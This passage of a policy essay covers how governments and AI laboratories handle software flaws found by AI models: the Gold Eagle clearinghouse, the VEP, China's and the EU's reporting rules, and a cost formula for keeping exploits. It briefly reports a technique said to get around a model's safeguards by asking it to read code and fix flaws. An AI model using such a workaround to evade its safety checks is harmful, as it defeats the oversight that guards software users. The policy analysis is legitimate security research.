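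A clearinghouse also can't fix the vulnerabilities. In *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that coordination "does not create the engineers, maintenance windows or vendor resources" that fixes require. Anthropic's figures support this, since they show a known patch for about one in eight reports. Ranking fixes by importance helps when there are too many to install, but Moussouris doubts that one central list can suit a hospital, a bank and a federal agency.

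The strongest argument for the program may be the help it can offer after a patch exists. The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminals are attacking, and it can tell a hospital which update to install first or how to protect a machine that cannot be updated. Lorenc considers this an important role for the government. But officials would need to be in contact with hospitals, and critics of the Treasury's leadership say it lacks such relationships with the security world. Choosing the Treasury makes some sense because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, but a structure that suits banks may not reach a rural hospital.

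According to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA planned to launch its own reporting platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September, and anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use it since 17 November. Finders can still contact CERT/CC through the old platform, VINCE. The notice doesn't mention Gold Eagle, so it is unclear which platform now receives the clearinghouse's selected reports. The government doesn't appear to have published how many reports Gold Eagle has handled or how many led to patches. Moussouris had urged the government to measure repair times from the start, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the program had helped.

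### What protects a report after the government receives it

Gold Eagle began receiving flaws before the government had explained how it would protect them. At the launch, officials told The Record that they were still creating a system to share flaws without leaks. The next day, SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* noted that officials had not said who would run the program day to day or how they would protect sensitive data. Two weeks later, K&L Gates still found no published confidentiality rules.

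This is a serious gap because a store of unpatched flaws is worth stealing. Moussouris asked why an attacker would break into a thousand organizations when a single "bug jackpot" was available. The danger grows the longer reports wait there, as it does with a laboratory's own collection.

Carnegie Mellon runs CERT/CC through a federally funded research center. Such centers must stay independent and avoid conflicts of interest so that companies can trust them with their secrets. But the Pentagon sponsors this one, and K&L Gates points out that such centers owe their sponsors full disclosure of their affairs. A laboratory therefore shouldn't assume that a university platform keeps its findings from the defense establishment, though the disclosure duty doesn't mean that the NSA reads incoming reports.

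The main legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. When its conditions are met, it shields companies from some lawsuits over sharing information about threats and exempts what they share from Freedom of Information Act requests. Agencies may use the information only for a short list of purposes, including protecting computer systems, identifying threats and flaws, and dealing with specific threats of death or serious harm. Using a reported flaw to read a foreign ministry's files doesn't obviously fit any of them, although an agency pursuing a terrorist plot might be able to argue that its use qualifies.

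K&L Gates warns that the law behind these limits might not cover a report sent through a university's platform, because that may not count as sharing with the federal government. The law also lapsed in September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

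Under the law's terms, information that companies share before the law lapses stays protected, so a gap would mainly affect new reports. An official told The Record that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research that uncertainty about legal protection could already discourage companies from reporting flaws, especially those that have no fix. The clearinghouse could learn the most from reports of unfixed flaws, which would also do the most damage if they leaked.

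An individual like Ines has weaker protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a vendor from suing her, and a future administration could withdraw it.

### Whether a finding sent to Gold Eagle enters the VEP

The June order doesn't settle whether the government could keep a laboratory's finding secret after receiving it through Gold Eagle. The answer therefore depends on the 2017 charter, which doesn't require agencies to submit a flaw for review if the vendor already knows about it.

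Suppose a laboratory's model finds the flaw in Marlow's program, and the laboratory tells Marlow on 5 March and Gold Eagle on 6 March. Because Marlow already knows about the flaw, it falls outside the VEP, and no board reviews what the agencies do with the report, just as when the NSA finds a flaw after Ines has reported it. An agency could use the flaw for the 67 days until Marlow's patch without breaking the charter. The only limits would be those in the 2015 law, if it covers the report, and any terms the laboratory has agreed with Gold Eagle.

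If the laboratory tells only Gold Eagle, the flaw meets the VEP's threshold, because Marlow does not know about it. The charter does not exempt the Treasury or CISA, so read literally, it would require one of them to submit the flaw. The board could then vote to restrict it, which would leave the hospitals exposed even if the laboratory had reported the flaw to protect them. If the board chose disclosure instead, a dispute could still delay telling Marlow by five weeks or more.

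Officials probably don't intend this. A clearinghouse that exists to get flaws patched could rely on the charter's exception for government researchers who mean to disclose a flaw rapidly. The exception doesn't fit perfectly, because the laboratory's employees are not government researchers, but it fits better if the clearinghouse's own engineers reproduce the flaw before passing it on. The exception also permits rapid disclosure but doesn't require it. The government could remove the doubt by stating publicly that it will send every confirmed report to the vendor within a fixed number of days and will not submit any of them for possible restriction.

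Some flaws covered by confidentiality agreements can bypass the board, so a laboratory that asks Gold Eagle for strict confidentiality might help keep its finding from the board. Better terms would allow the government to tell the vendor and affected users about the flaw, but forbid it to use the flaw for anything else.

It can also be hard to establish when a vendor becomes "aware" of a flaw. An email that nobody at Marlow has opened may not be enough. By early November, maintainers had left more than a quarter of the reports that Anthropic counted as received unacknowledged. A laboratory that wants to keep a finding out of the VEP should get an acknowledgment from the vendor before it contacts Gold Eagle. But a laboratory most needs a coordinator when the vendor doesn't answer, which is also when the flaw is most likely to meet the threshold. In that case, it can ask CERT/CC for help reaching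 the vendor and set its own publication date, so that official silence can't last indefinitely.

Agencies could benefit from the reports without exploiting any of the flaws described in them. If the NSA compares incoming reports with its own stockpile, it can learn from a match that a secret exploit will soon stop working, and it may decide to use the exploit while it still can. A match is also strong evidence of rediscovery. The VEP board could use it to reconsider similar flaws that the government has kept, and publishing the total number of matches each year would give outsiders their first direct measure of how often private finders and the NSA discover the same flaws.

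### China's two-day rule

China requires vendors to share reports of flaws in network products with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, under Article 7 of its 2021 rules, as The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* explains. Three government bodies issued the rules on 12 July 2021, and the rules took effect on 1 September, according to the lawyers Duan and Xie (2021). Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still gives the two-day limit, but describes the duty as one for network operators. The information must cover the product, the affected versions and the technical characteristics of the flaw, but the rules don't list a working exploit among the required items.

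Not everyone who finds a flaw has to report it. Article 6 only encourages people to tell the vendor, according to a summary of disclosure laws by the bug bounty company HackerOne. But finders may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the vendor and the ministry, and they may not give unpublished details to foreigners other than the vendor. If Ines worked in Shanghai, she could write to Marlow in another country, but she couldn't use her usual threat to publish on 3 June whether or not Marlow had finished the patch.

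If Marlow sells its program in China and the rules apply to it, the ministry should learn of the flaw by 7 March, two days after Ines's report. The patch appears on 12 May, so the Chinese state would know about the flaw for 66 days before hospitals could fix it. The same could happen to an American laboratory's finding, because once the laboratory tells an international vendor, it may have no say in whether the vendor's Chinese office passes on the details. Leaving out the working exploit would give the ministry less information, but that may make little difference if the ministry's experts have a capable AI model.

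The best-known enforcement case involved Log4j, a free program that records events inside other software. In November 2021, a researcher at Alibaba's cloud division found a flaw that let attackers take control of servers across the internet. The company told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, on 24 November. The Chinese ministry said it heard about the flaw from someone else on 9 December. Later that month, it suspended Alibaba's cloud division from its information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not reported the flaw promptly.

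Alibaba had followed the usual standards of coordinated disclosure by telling the people who could repair the program and giving them time to do it. The two-day duty didn't clearly apply, because Article 7 is mainly about a vendor's own products and Log4j belonged to Apache. The penalty was mild, but it showed other Chinese companies that the ministry expected to hear early about important flaws, even when the rules didn't clearly require it. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the flaw in 2022, was concerned that the rules could give the Chinese government time to exploit flaws before defenders could patch them.

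It is harder to establish whether Chinese state hackers use the reports. A 2023 study by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how the ministry's information could reach China's civilian intelligence service. B2B Cyber Security reports in a summary of the study that its experts suspected the hackers were getting zero-days from the ministry's database. In 2022, Microsoft had suggested that the growing use of zero-days by Chinese state groups probably reflected the first full year of the rules.

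This evidence shows that intelligence officers have access and a motive, but no public case appears to trace an attack to a particular mandatory report. Chinese groups also have other sources, including their own researchers and private contractors. Google's analysts attributed the use of seven zero-days to these groups in 2022, 12 in 2023 and five in 2024. These figures don't show the steady increase one might expect if the database had become a main source, but they are too small to rule out some benefit from it, and they omit undetected attacks.

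The ministry can also use the reports defensively, for example to warn Chinese hospitals. Mosk found no change in Chinese disclosure around the Glasswing launch, so China has not visibly responded to Anthropic's restricted models by hiding more flaws. But that result covers only what companies publish, and an intelligence agency may have used a flaw for months before a company publishes it. A cautious finder should assume that Chinese intelligence can read what the ministry receives, but should still report flaws to vendors with Chinese operations, because silence would leave their customers exposed to anyone else who finds the same flaw.

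### The European duty to report flaws under attack

The European Union also requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products before a fix exists, but only when they learn of reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. This duty comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of products with digital components. The duty took effect on 11 September 2026 and covers products that were already on the market.

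Suppose Marlow sells in Europe and receives Ines's report on 5 March of a year in which the act applies. It does not have to report the flaw yet, because Ines tested it only on her own machine. On 20 April, a hospital in Lyon tells Marlow that intruders have used the flaw to steal patient records. Marlow must send officials an early warning by 21 April and, by 23 April, describe the general nature of the flaw and the attack and any steps users can take. It releases the patch on 12 May and must send a final, fuller report within 14 days. It must also inform affected users, including hospitals.

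Marlow sends these notices through a single European platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to the computer security response team of the country where Marlow has its main European base. The national team normally passes them to its counterparts in other countries where Marlow sells the program. An AI laboratory has no such duty for flaws it finds in other companies' products, although it can report them voluntarily. If attackers exploit a flaw in software the laboratory sells in Europe, the laboratory has to report it like any other manufacturer.

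The EU requires reports only of flaws under attack, which keeps the number reported far below China's. Google Threat Intelligence Group's count for 2026 averages about 18 exploited flaws a month worldwide, a tiny fraction of those that became public. Even if European manufacturers and their customers detect many attacks that Google missed, most flaws found by AI will never reach the EU's reporting platform. A thief who broke into the platform would find relatively few flaws, but would know that each can be exploited.

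In October 2023, dozens of security researchers signed an open letter against the original proposal. They argued that sending unpatched flaws to many government bodies within 24 hours would give thieves a tempting target, and that the draft didn't stop governments from using the flaws for spying. They also worried that companies would become less willing to work with researchers if each report could lead to a notice to the authorities. They asked legislators either to drop the requirement or to ban intelligence and offensive use of the flaws, exempt good-faith research, and delay reporting until 72 hours after a fix was available.

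The legislators accepted part of this. Good-faith testing doesn't trigger the duty, because it involves no malicious actor. The national team that first receives a notice can delay passing it to other countries if it has justified security grounds, for instance while the finder and vendor are coordinating disclosure. In particularly exceptional cases, ENISA at first receives only general information about the product and the attack. But they kept the 24-hour deadline and the duty to report before a patch exists, and the final act doesn't explicitly ban intelligence use.

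The lack of a ban does less damage than it would under the Chinese rule, because somebody hostile is already using the flaw by the time Marlow sends a notice. Early warnings to other countries may therefore save more systems than an opportunistic spy agency could attack. The early notices also don't have to include the faulty code or a working exploit. That safeguard was stronger when the act passed, since a description such as "malformed requests give control of the file server" would have left an expert with weeks of work. An agency could now give that description and Marlow's program to a capable model and perhaps find the flaw in an afternoon, three weeks before the patch.

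## Choosing a handling rule for exploits found by AI

Once reporting duties have settled which officials hear about a flaw, a government still has to decide who else may know about it, and for how long. Five rules cover most existing and proposed practices. A country can use several at once, for example one for its intelligence agencies and another for private laboratories.

| Rule | Who may know | For how long | Who defends it |
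|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket classification of all serious AI findings | People with a clearance and a need to know | 10 years by default | No known advocate |
| Classification only of what the government finds or buys | Agencies, plus the vendor if the VEP board discloses | Until disclosure, with a yearly review | US and British governments |
| Private embargo with a deadline | Finder, vendor and any coordinator | Usually 30 to 90 days | Anthropic, Google's Project Zero |
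| Split handling of flaw, fix and exploit | Everyone for the flaw and the fix, maintainers for the exploit | The exploit stays private indefinitely | Linux kernel developers |
| Control of the model | Approved users, for whatever the model finds | Until an uncontrolled model catches up | White House, Anthropic and, more loosely, OpenAI |

### Support for the five rules

Blanket classification would need a new law, and nobody prominent appears to have asked for one. The closest thing to such a call in public debate is a comparison with the atomic bomb. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, called Mythos "Anthropic's nuclear moment", though it did not claim that the two are equally destructive. The comparison better supports guarding Mythos itself, as governments guard enriched uranium, than classifying each flaw it finds. Even China's strict rules let a finder tell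 the vendor. Blanket classification is still worth considering, because a government may adopt it after a severe attack even if nobody supported it a month earlier.

People who defend classifying only the government's own findings mostly want the government to have more exploits. In the Atlantic Council report *Crash (exploit) and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen (2025) treats zero-days as a strategic resource in competition with China and asks whether the United States can acquire enough. The report's recommendations include a government-sponsored broker to buy exploits, larger budgets, and research on generating exploit chains automatically. None of these measures requires officials to classify what Ines or an AI laboratory finds and wants fixed.

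Ines used a private embargo with Marlow, and defenders of that rule now argue mainly about how long the embargo should last. Linux kernel developers have gone further by handling the parts of a finding differently. Their *Security bugs* page tells anyone who found a flaw with AI help to treat it as public. The finder should propose a tested fix but should not publish the reproducer, the code that triggers the flaw. The report only mentions that a reproducer exists, and maintainers can ask for it privately. For flaws that are not yet public, the developers may hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. They count from when the fix is ready, whereas Anthropic counts from when the report arrives.

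Split handling depends on attackers not being able to easily build the exploit from the description, and AI is making that easier to do. The kernel developers lose little by split handling, since they expect others to find the same bugs anyway and can often merge a fix within days. Marlow's fix took 68 days, and if Ines had posted her description on 5 March, attackers would have had it for all that time.

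The supporters of model control disagree about how tight it should be. In spring 2026 the White House reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to another 70 companies (Uren, 2026, *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*). OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-5.5 to every customer, with safeguards it would relax for defenders who verified their identity. Rostoum explains for CEPA that OpenAI calls this approach "controlled acceleration". Uren points out that the White House had cracked down on the more cautious company, although AISI had found GPT-5.5 might be better than Mythos at cyber tasks.

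### The case for classification

The most practical argument for secrecy is that organizations patch slowly. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) reports that five years ago attackers took about ten months to exploit a flaw after its disclosure, and that they now take three hours. Organizations take 243 days on average to patch. Mosk's medians of 6 and 17 days suggest that three hours is not typical, but by any of these figures, a hospital that takes 243 days to patch is exposed for most of that time. Rob Joyce, who defended the VEP in 2017, told a conference in September 2025 that "We suck at patching" (TechCentral.ie, 2025). The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) expects AI to turn patches into attacks as soon as vendors publish them. If a patch helps attackers immediately but protects most users only months later, keeping the flaw secret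 can seem less harmful than disclosing it.

But if secrecy delays Marlow's patch by a year, the slow hospital will still take 243 days to install it. The delay helps only if somebody uses it, for instance to make updates automatic or retire old servers. A Secret marking hides the reason to hurry from the people who would do that work.

Classifying serious findings temporarily is more tempting than doing so permanently, but it would prolong the dangerous period it was meant to cover. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, expects AI discovery to favor defenders in the end but predicts a rough 2026 and 2027 because patches reach users slowly. A government could propose to classify serious findings until then. However, the rough period ends when vendors have repaired the old flaws and users have installed the repairs, and classification would delay both.

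Some systems can't be patched. Healey lists medical devices, old hospital hardware, satellites, weapons systems and industrial equipment among those that AI-based defenses may not reach. If the maker of a factory controller has closed, publishing a flaw in it would show attackers how to break in when owners have no patch to install. That is a good reason to withhold technical details, such as which request breaks the controller, but owners still need to be warned that it is dangerous so they can disconnect or replace it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Not all mitigations are created equal* advises owners to find out what is on their networks and to move away from products that are no longer supported. The warning should not be marked Secret, because very few waterworks would then receive it.

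Flaws in the government's own secret systems are the easiest to justify classifying. An official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive US government systems, some within hours, during tests with intelligence agencies, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that finding the flaws did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The existing order allows agencies to classify such findings, and the people who must fix the flaws can get clearances. If a flaw is in a commercial database, the agency can describe the flaw to the database's maker and classify only the fact that a secret network uses the product.

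The only argument for classifying everyone's findings is that intelligence agencies need exploits. Matthew Green expects vendors' AI searches to shrink the supply of exploits that governments use. An agency that classifies only its own findings can't prevent this, because a private finder can report the same flaw at any time. A rule covering everyone could stop domestic reports, but a researcher in Seoul could still tell the vendor, and a criminal anywhere could still use the flaw. The government would leave its own country's hospitals vulnerable in order to delay a loss that foreign finders could cause anyway, and few intelligence operations seem valuable enough to justify that.

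### The case against classification

The first objection is that the people who fix software mostly lack clearances. A supporter of classification can reply that the government could clear more of them, and that large vendors probably employ some cleared people already. That might work for a few big companies, but not for the Linux kernel, whose security team says it is not a formal body and cannot enter into any nondisclosure agreement. Access to Secret information requires such an agreement, so the kernel project would need an exemption, and other volunteer projects would have a good claim to one too.

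Secrecy also wastes finders' time. Slashdot quotes Torvalds complaining that handling AI-found flaws on a private list makes duplication worse because "the reporters can't even see each other's reports". A classified list would extend this problem to everyone without a clearance. Fifty companies could each spend a week confirming a flaw that the government had held for months. More broadly, *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the think tank CSIS, warns that attackers will outrun patches unless defenders can make full use of AI to find, rank and repair flaws.

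Clearances can't solve the problem of warning foreign users. Healey expects many countries to depend on American or Chinese companies for their cyber defense, and thinks this dependence will be especially bitter as international tensions rise. Those countries would have even less reason to trust an American company that could not lawfully tell them about a software flaw in their hospitals. The United States could share classified warnings with allied governments, but those governments would then have to warn private users without revealing the secret. Melissa Hathaway, who has written on US cyber policy, calls instead for a coordinated national and international effort that includes vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency response organizations. Schneier (2026) summarizes her article in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*.

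Weak oversight is a less permanent objection, since Congress could fix it. Lindsey Polley, who wrote her dissertation on the VEP, argued that its structure makes it less able to promote longer-term social good, according to a summary of her interview with Lawfare. A supporter of classification can answer that the US should add independent inspectors, as Britain has, and then classify the exploits. That order matters because the US government has published only one year's count of disclosures, which gives outsiders little reason to trust it with a rule that would cover thousands of private findings, few of which any agency would want to use.

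### Whether to control the finding or the model

Another objection is that classifying a finding achieves little if anyone with a similar model can find it again. The duplicate reports that Linux developers receive are good evidence for this. The kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that duplicates were arriving within the few days it took to merge a fix. In May, Torvalds proposed handling such findings publicly as a rule, but only those made with more or less standard tools, not flaws that took special hardware or "nation-state level efforts" to find.

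Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, objected in the same discussion that although anyone can find such a flaw, someone has to look for it, and publishing it draws the attention of people who would never have searched. His example was Dirty Frag, a flaw that became public with its own website but no patch after someone reportedly broke the embargo.

Both positions can be right, because they apply to different rates of rediscovery. Suppose others rediscover half the flaws in a heavily scanned program within a week. The chance that nobody else finds a given flaw within 30 days is then 0.5^(30/7), or about 5%, so a month of secrecy is almost worthless. If others instead take a year to rediscover half the flaws, which is still well above the rate in older estimates, the chance is 0.5^(30/365), or 94%. Marlow's program is probably closer to the second case, since few people have both a copy and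 a reason to scan it.

The argument is therefore much stronger against long secrets than short ones. If a flaw has a 50% chance of becoming known each year, it has about one chance in a thousand of staying secret for the ten years that classification lasts by default. An embargo gives up secrecy in return for a repair while the secrecy still has some value, whereas classification blocks the repair from the first day to protect secrecy that loses value every month.

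When someone makes a finding with a hosted model, the company hosting the model also has a copy from the start. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). If Ines had used that model, Anthropic could have had a copy of her finding before she wrote to Marlow.

If the model can reproduce the findings, controlling the model may seem better than controlling each finding, because one decision then covers every flaw it would have found. An article in Lawfare argues that managed access gives defenders time to sort, fix and distribute patches before attackers get the same ability. It cites the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which disrupted airports, to show why vendors and administrators can't skip the testing.

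Uren doubts that the head start is worth much. He describes an experiment in which Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, used older commercial and open-weight models to rediscover flaws that Mythos had found. Provos directed the models with an orchestration harness, software that leads a model through many separate steps. Uren concludes that restricting the newest models to approved users for 90 days would probably achieve less than people hope.

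The experiment does not show that older models are equivalent to the newest ones, because Provos is an expert and anyone who knows that Mythos found something in a program has a better idea of where to look. Uren infers that experts with older models can come close to novices with new ones. Model control therefore mainly holds back novices, which helps against the many ordinary criminals but much less against a foreign intelligence agency.

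On 12 June 2026, the government tried a blunt form of model control, an export directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by shutting both models off for everyone. It believed the directive was prompted by a technique for getting around Fable's safeguards by asking it to read code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had identified a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. This is only Anthropic's account, but the government's letter gave no specific details that would contradict it.

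*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, criticized the lack of a published technical threshold or a visible way to appeal. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 went first to selected American organizations with government approval. Vetted defenders therefore lost access to the model for almost three weeks while comparable ones stayed on sale. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that such controls can also apply to internal tools that send requests to the model, and to foreign employees who use it only indirectly. Software companies would then face some of the same problems with foreign staff that classification causes.

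Anthropic does not object to model control in principle. It wants a statute that lets the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process. The statute would also have to specify who judges the models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA has a key role in the current voluntary testing program and wants access to all AI models. The agency is well qualified to judge them, but it also has an interest in using the vulnerabilities they find, so somebody else should probably make the final decision.

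Controlling AI models does not clear the backlog of flaws that people have already found, and Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* treats that backlog as the real constraint. A head start helps only to the extent that defenders use it to clear the backlog.

### Healey and Daniel's case for changing the VEP

In September 2026 Healey and Daniel argued that the US government needs to change how it keeps some software flaws for offensive use, because AI will soon find many more of them. They accept some secrecy, and acknowledge that most governments conduct offensive cyber operations to protect themselves, steal secrets or disrupt adversaries. But they recall that NSA hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendor, and that the government needed a process for deciding which flaws to disclose.

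Healey's July article gives a reason to think the balance has changed. He compares the near future to the early 2000s, when worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) spread quickly because nearly all computers had the same flaws. One worm, SQL Slammer, scanned more than 90% of the internet in under ten minutes. He cites an estimate that worms caused over $250 billion in losses, in 2025 dollars, between 1999 and 2004. He expects AI to make widespread flaws the main cause of harm again for some years.

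Healey also argues that elite spies depend more on deception, meaning staying hidden for months, than on any particular flaw. If he is right on both points, the government should stockpile fewer flaws in popular products, because each one can do more damage in the wrong hands and a patient intelligence agency loses less by giving one up.

The number of flaws found by AI would also strain the review process. Suppose agencies using AI submit 1,000 flaws a month and disagree about only one in ten. The Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, would have 100 disputes to settle at each meeting. At ten minutes each, they would take nearly 17 hours, not counting the board's yearly reviews of flaws it had already kept secret. Members could delegate the work, but who did it and what instructions they were given would then matter more than any question on the charter's list.

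Several changes would ease this problem. The board could set an expiry date on each restriction, after which the agency would need a new decision to keep the flaw secret. It could also run publicly available models on the product, with simple instructions, to see whether they rediscover the flaw. If they do, the board should usually disclose it. If they don't, the evidence is weaker, because a different model or a better prompt might succeed. The test would need an open-weight model on the government's own machines, since using a hosted one could reveal the flaw to its provider. The security company Rapid7 also calls for updating the VEP and proposes that people who rank flaws consider exploits that an AI model has demonstrated.

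A defender of stockpiles could use the flood argument to reply that, as Ablon and Bogart noted, keeping one flaw does little harm when flaws are plentiful. This would be persuasive if attackers chose flaws at random from an endless supply, but the rediscovery test would pick out the flaws that several people are likely to find.

### A sum for one flaw and one more year

An official who reviews a secret flaw can reduce much of this to one comparison. Let *V* be the operational value of keeping the exploit for another year, measured as the most the government would sensibly pay for another way to get the same result. Let *p* be the chance that someone hostile finds or steals it in that year, and *H* the harm that person would cause. The agency should hold the flaw only if

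*V* > *p* × *H*

Disclosure causes harm too, until users have installed the patch. If *D* is that harm, holding the flaw avoids it, at least for now, and the condition becomes

*V* > *p* × *H* − *D*

The calculation of *p* starts with the rediscovery rate and excludes friendly finders. If others have a 50% chance of finding the flaw and half of them are hostile, the chance of a hostile discovery is 25%. With a 2.5% chance of a leak as well, *p* is 1 − 0.75 × 0.975, or about 27%. All the figures in the following table are invented, and each case uses the same assumptions about leaks and hostile finders.

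| | Flaw in a popular browser | Flaw in an unpatchable industrial controller | Flaw in a product used mainly by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rediscovery rate | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of hostile discovery or theft (*p*) | 27% | 7.4% | 12% |
| Harm if that happens (*H*) | $400 million | $1,000 million | $10 million |
| Expected harm of holding (*p* × *H*) | $108 million | $74 million | $1.2 million |
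| Harm from disclosure (*D*) | $5 million | $150 million if published | $1 million |
| Value needed to justify holding | $103 million | None | $0.2 million |
| Operational value (*V*) | $40 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| Result | Disclose | Don't publish | Hold |

Whether the agency should keep the browser flaw depends on the rediscovery rate. At the older estimate of 12.7% a year, *p* falls to about 8.7% and the expected harm to $35 million. The flaw's value and the avoided disclosure harm total $45 million, so the agency should keep it. Above a rediscovery rate of about 18%, the agency should disclose it. A decision to keep the flaw that was defensible in 2020 could therefore be wrong now, even if the exploit, the target and the browser's users are the same.

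For the industrial controller, the answer depends on how the government discloses the flaw. Publishing it would cause more expected harm in a year than keeping it secret. Suppose instead that officials privately warn the plants that own the controller, without giving technical details, and that this reduces the remaining harm to $10 million. Keeping the flaw secret would then have to be worth $64 million to justify not warning them. It is worth $20 million, so officials should give the warning as long as the harm that remains afterward is below $54 million. The harm may exceed that limit if there are thousands of owners, because one of them will probably reveal the warning.

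The estimate for publishing the controller flaw also makes secrecy look better than it is, because secrecy may only postpone the $150 million in harm from publication. Each year of secrecy has a net expected cost of about $54 million, so the total reaches that one-time harm within about three years. Secrecy is therefore reasonable if the plants' operators will soon replace the controllers anyway, but much less so if they plan to run them until 2045.

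The case of the adversary's product looks easy, and the result holds even if most of the inputs are badly wrong. Disclosure would be the better choice only if the harm were at least about $500 million, fifty times the assumed figure. The estimate could be that far off if the flaw is in a free component that thousands of other programs also use, as happened with Log4j. Before accepting the result, an analyst should check where else the faulty code runs.

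The comparison leaves out several things. It treats flaws one at a time, although a thief can take a whole collection at once. It also assumes that the exploit works all year, whereas a friendly finder may get it patched sooner, so *V* should be somewhat lower. Averages can obscure the risk of a disaster, because a 1% chance of losing $10 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $100 million. Someone also has to decide whether *H* includes patients in the adversary's hospitals. If it doesn't, flaws in foreign products will nearly always look safe to keep.

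The people who supply the numbers are not neutral either. The agency that wants the exploit knows most about its value, and the hospitals that would be harmed don't know they are part of the calculation. The VEP board should ask defenders to estimate *p*, *H* and *D*, and should record all the estimates so it can check them later.

An AI laboratory that wants a flaw fixed can use the same comparison with *V* set to zero. Telling the vendor privately adds very little harm, so the laboratory should nearly always do it at once. It should delay publication only while publishing would do more expected harm than silence, which usually means until users have a patch or the vendor has had a fair chance to write one.

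### Signs that a rule is failing

Whoever adopts a rule should decide in advance what would count as failure, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. For a private embargo, the most useful measure is the age of the findings. If the median age of flaws that a laboratory has confirmed but not reported is rising, the laboratory is finding more than it can handle. If it has reported the flaws and they remain unpatched, the vendors are causing the delay. Luta Security compares a disclosure program that lacks the internal capacity to process reports to "an organism without a digestive system", and a faster scanner will only add to the vendors' backlog.

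The board that decides which flaws the government keeps can compare its forecasts with what happens. Suppose it holds 100 flaws and estimated, for each one, a 5% chance that attackers would exploit it within a year. It should expect attackers to exploit about five that year. If they exploit fifteen, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, and the board should reconsider every flaw it kept on similar estimates. It should also check how long the government had held each exploited flaw and when the vendor could have fixed it. The count will miss undetected attacks, so a low count is weaker evidence about the forecasts than a high one.

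Split handling is failing if attacks regularly begin after a flaw is publicly described but before it is fixed. If that happens, the developers should keep descriptions private for a few days, even if this leads to more duplicate reports. Blanket classification would be failing if foreign vendors patched flaws that were still Secret in the United States, or if American vendors first learned of them from break-ins at their customers.

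Uren suggests testing model control by asking how many zero-days each new model finds, how severe they are, whether older and open-weight models find the same ones, and whether vendors fix them. If uncontrolled models find most of the same flaws within weeks, the restriction is hurting defenders more than attackers. The government may not have the data to answer these questions. In Glasswing's early months, Cybersecurity Dive reporter Geller said he did not think its partners had any formal duty to tell CISA what they found.

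Total numbers of flaws and attacks are poor signs by themselves. Schneier predicts that the number of discovered flaws will keep rising and then fall as AI runs out of flaws to find, so an increase may mean that the search is working. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites Google data showing that exploitation, which is more worrying, has almost doubled. But that total combines attacks on flaws that somebody had kept secret with attacks on flaws that victims hadn't patched, although a patch existed. The first kind calls for earlier disclosure and the second for help with patching, so investigators need to record, for each attack, who knew about the flaw beforehand and whether the victim could have fixed it.
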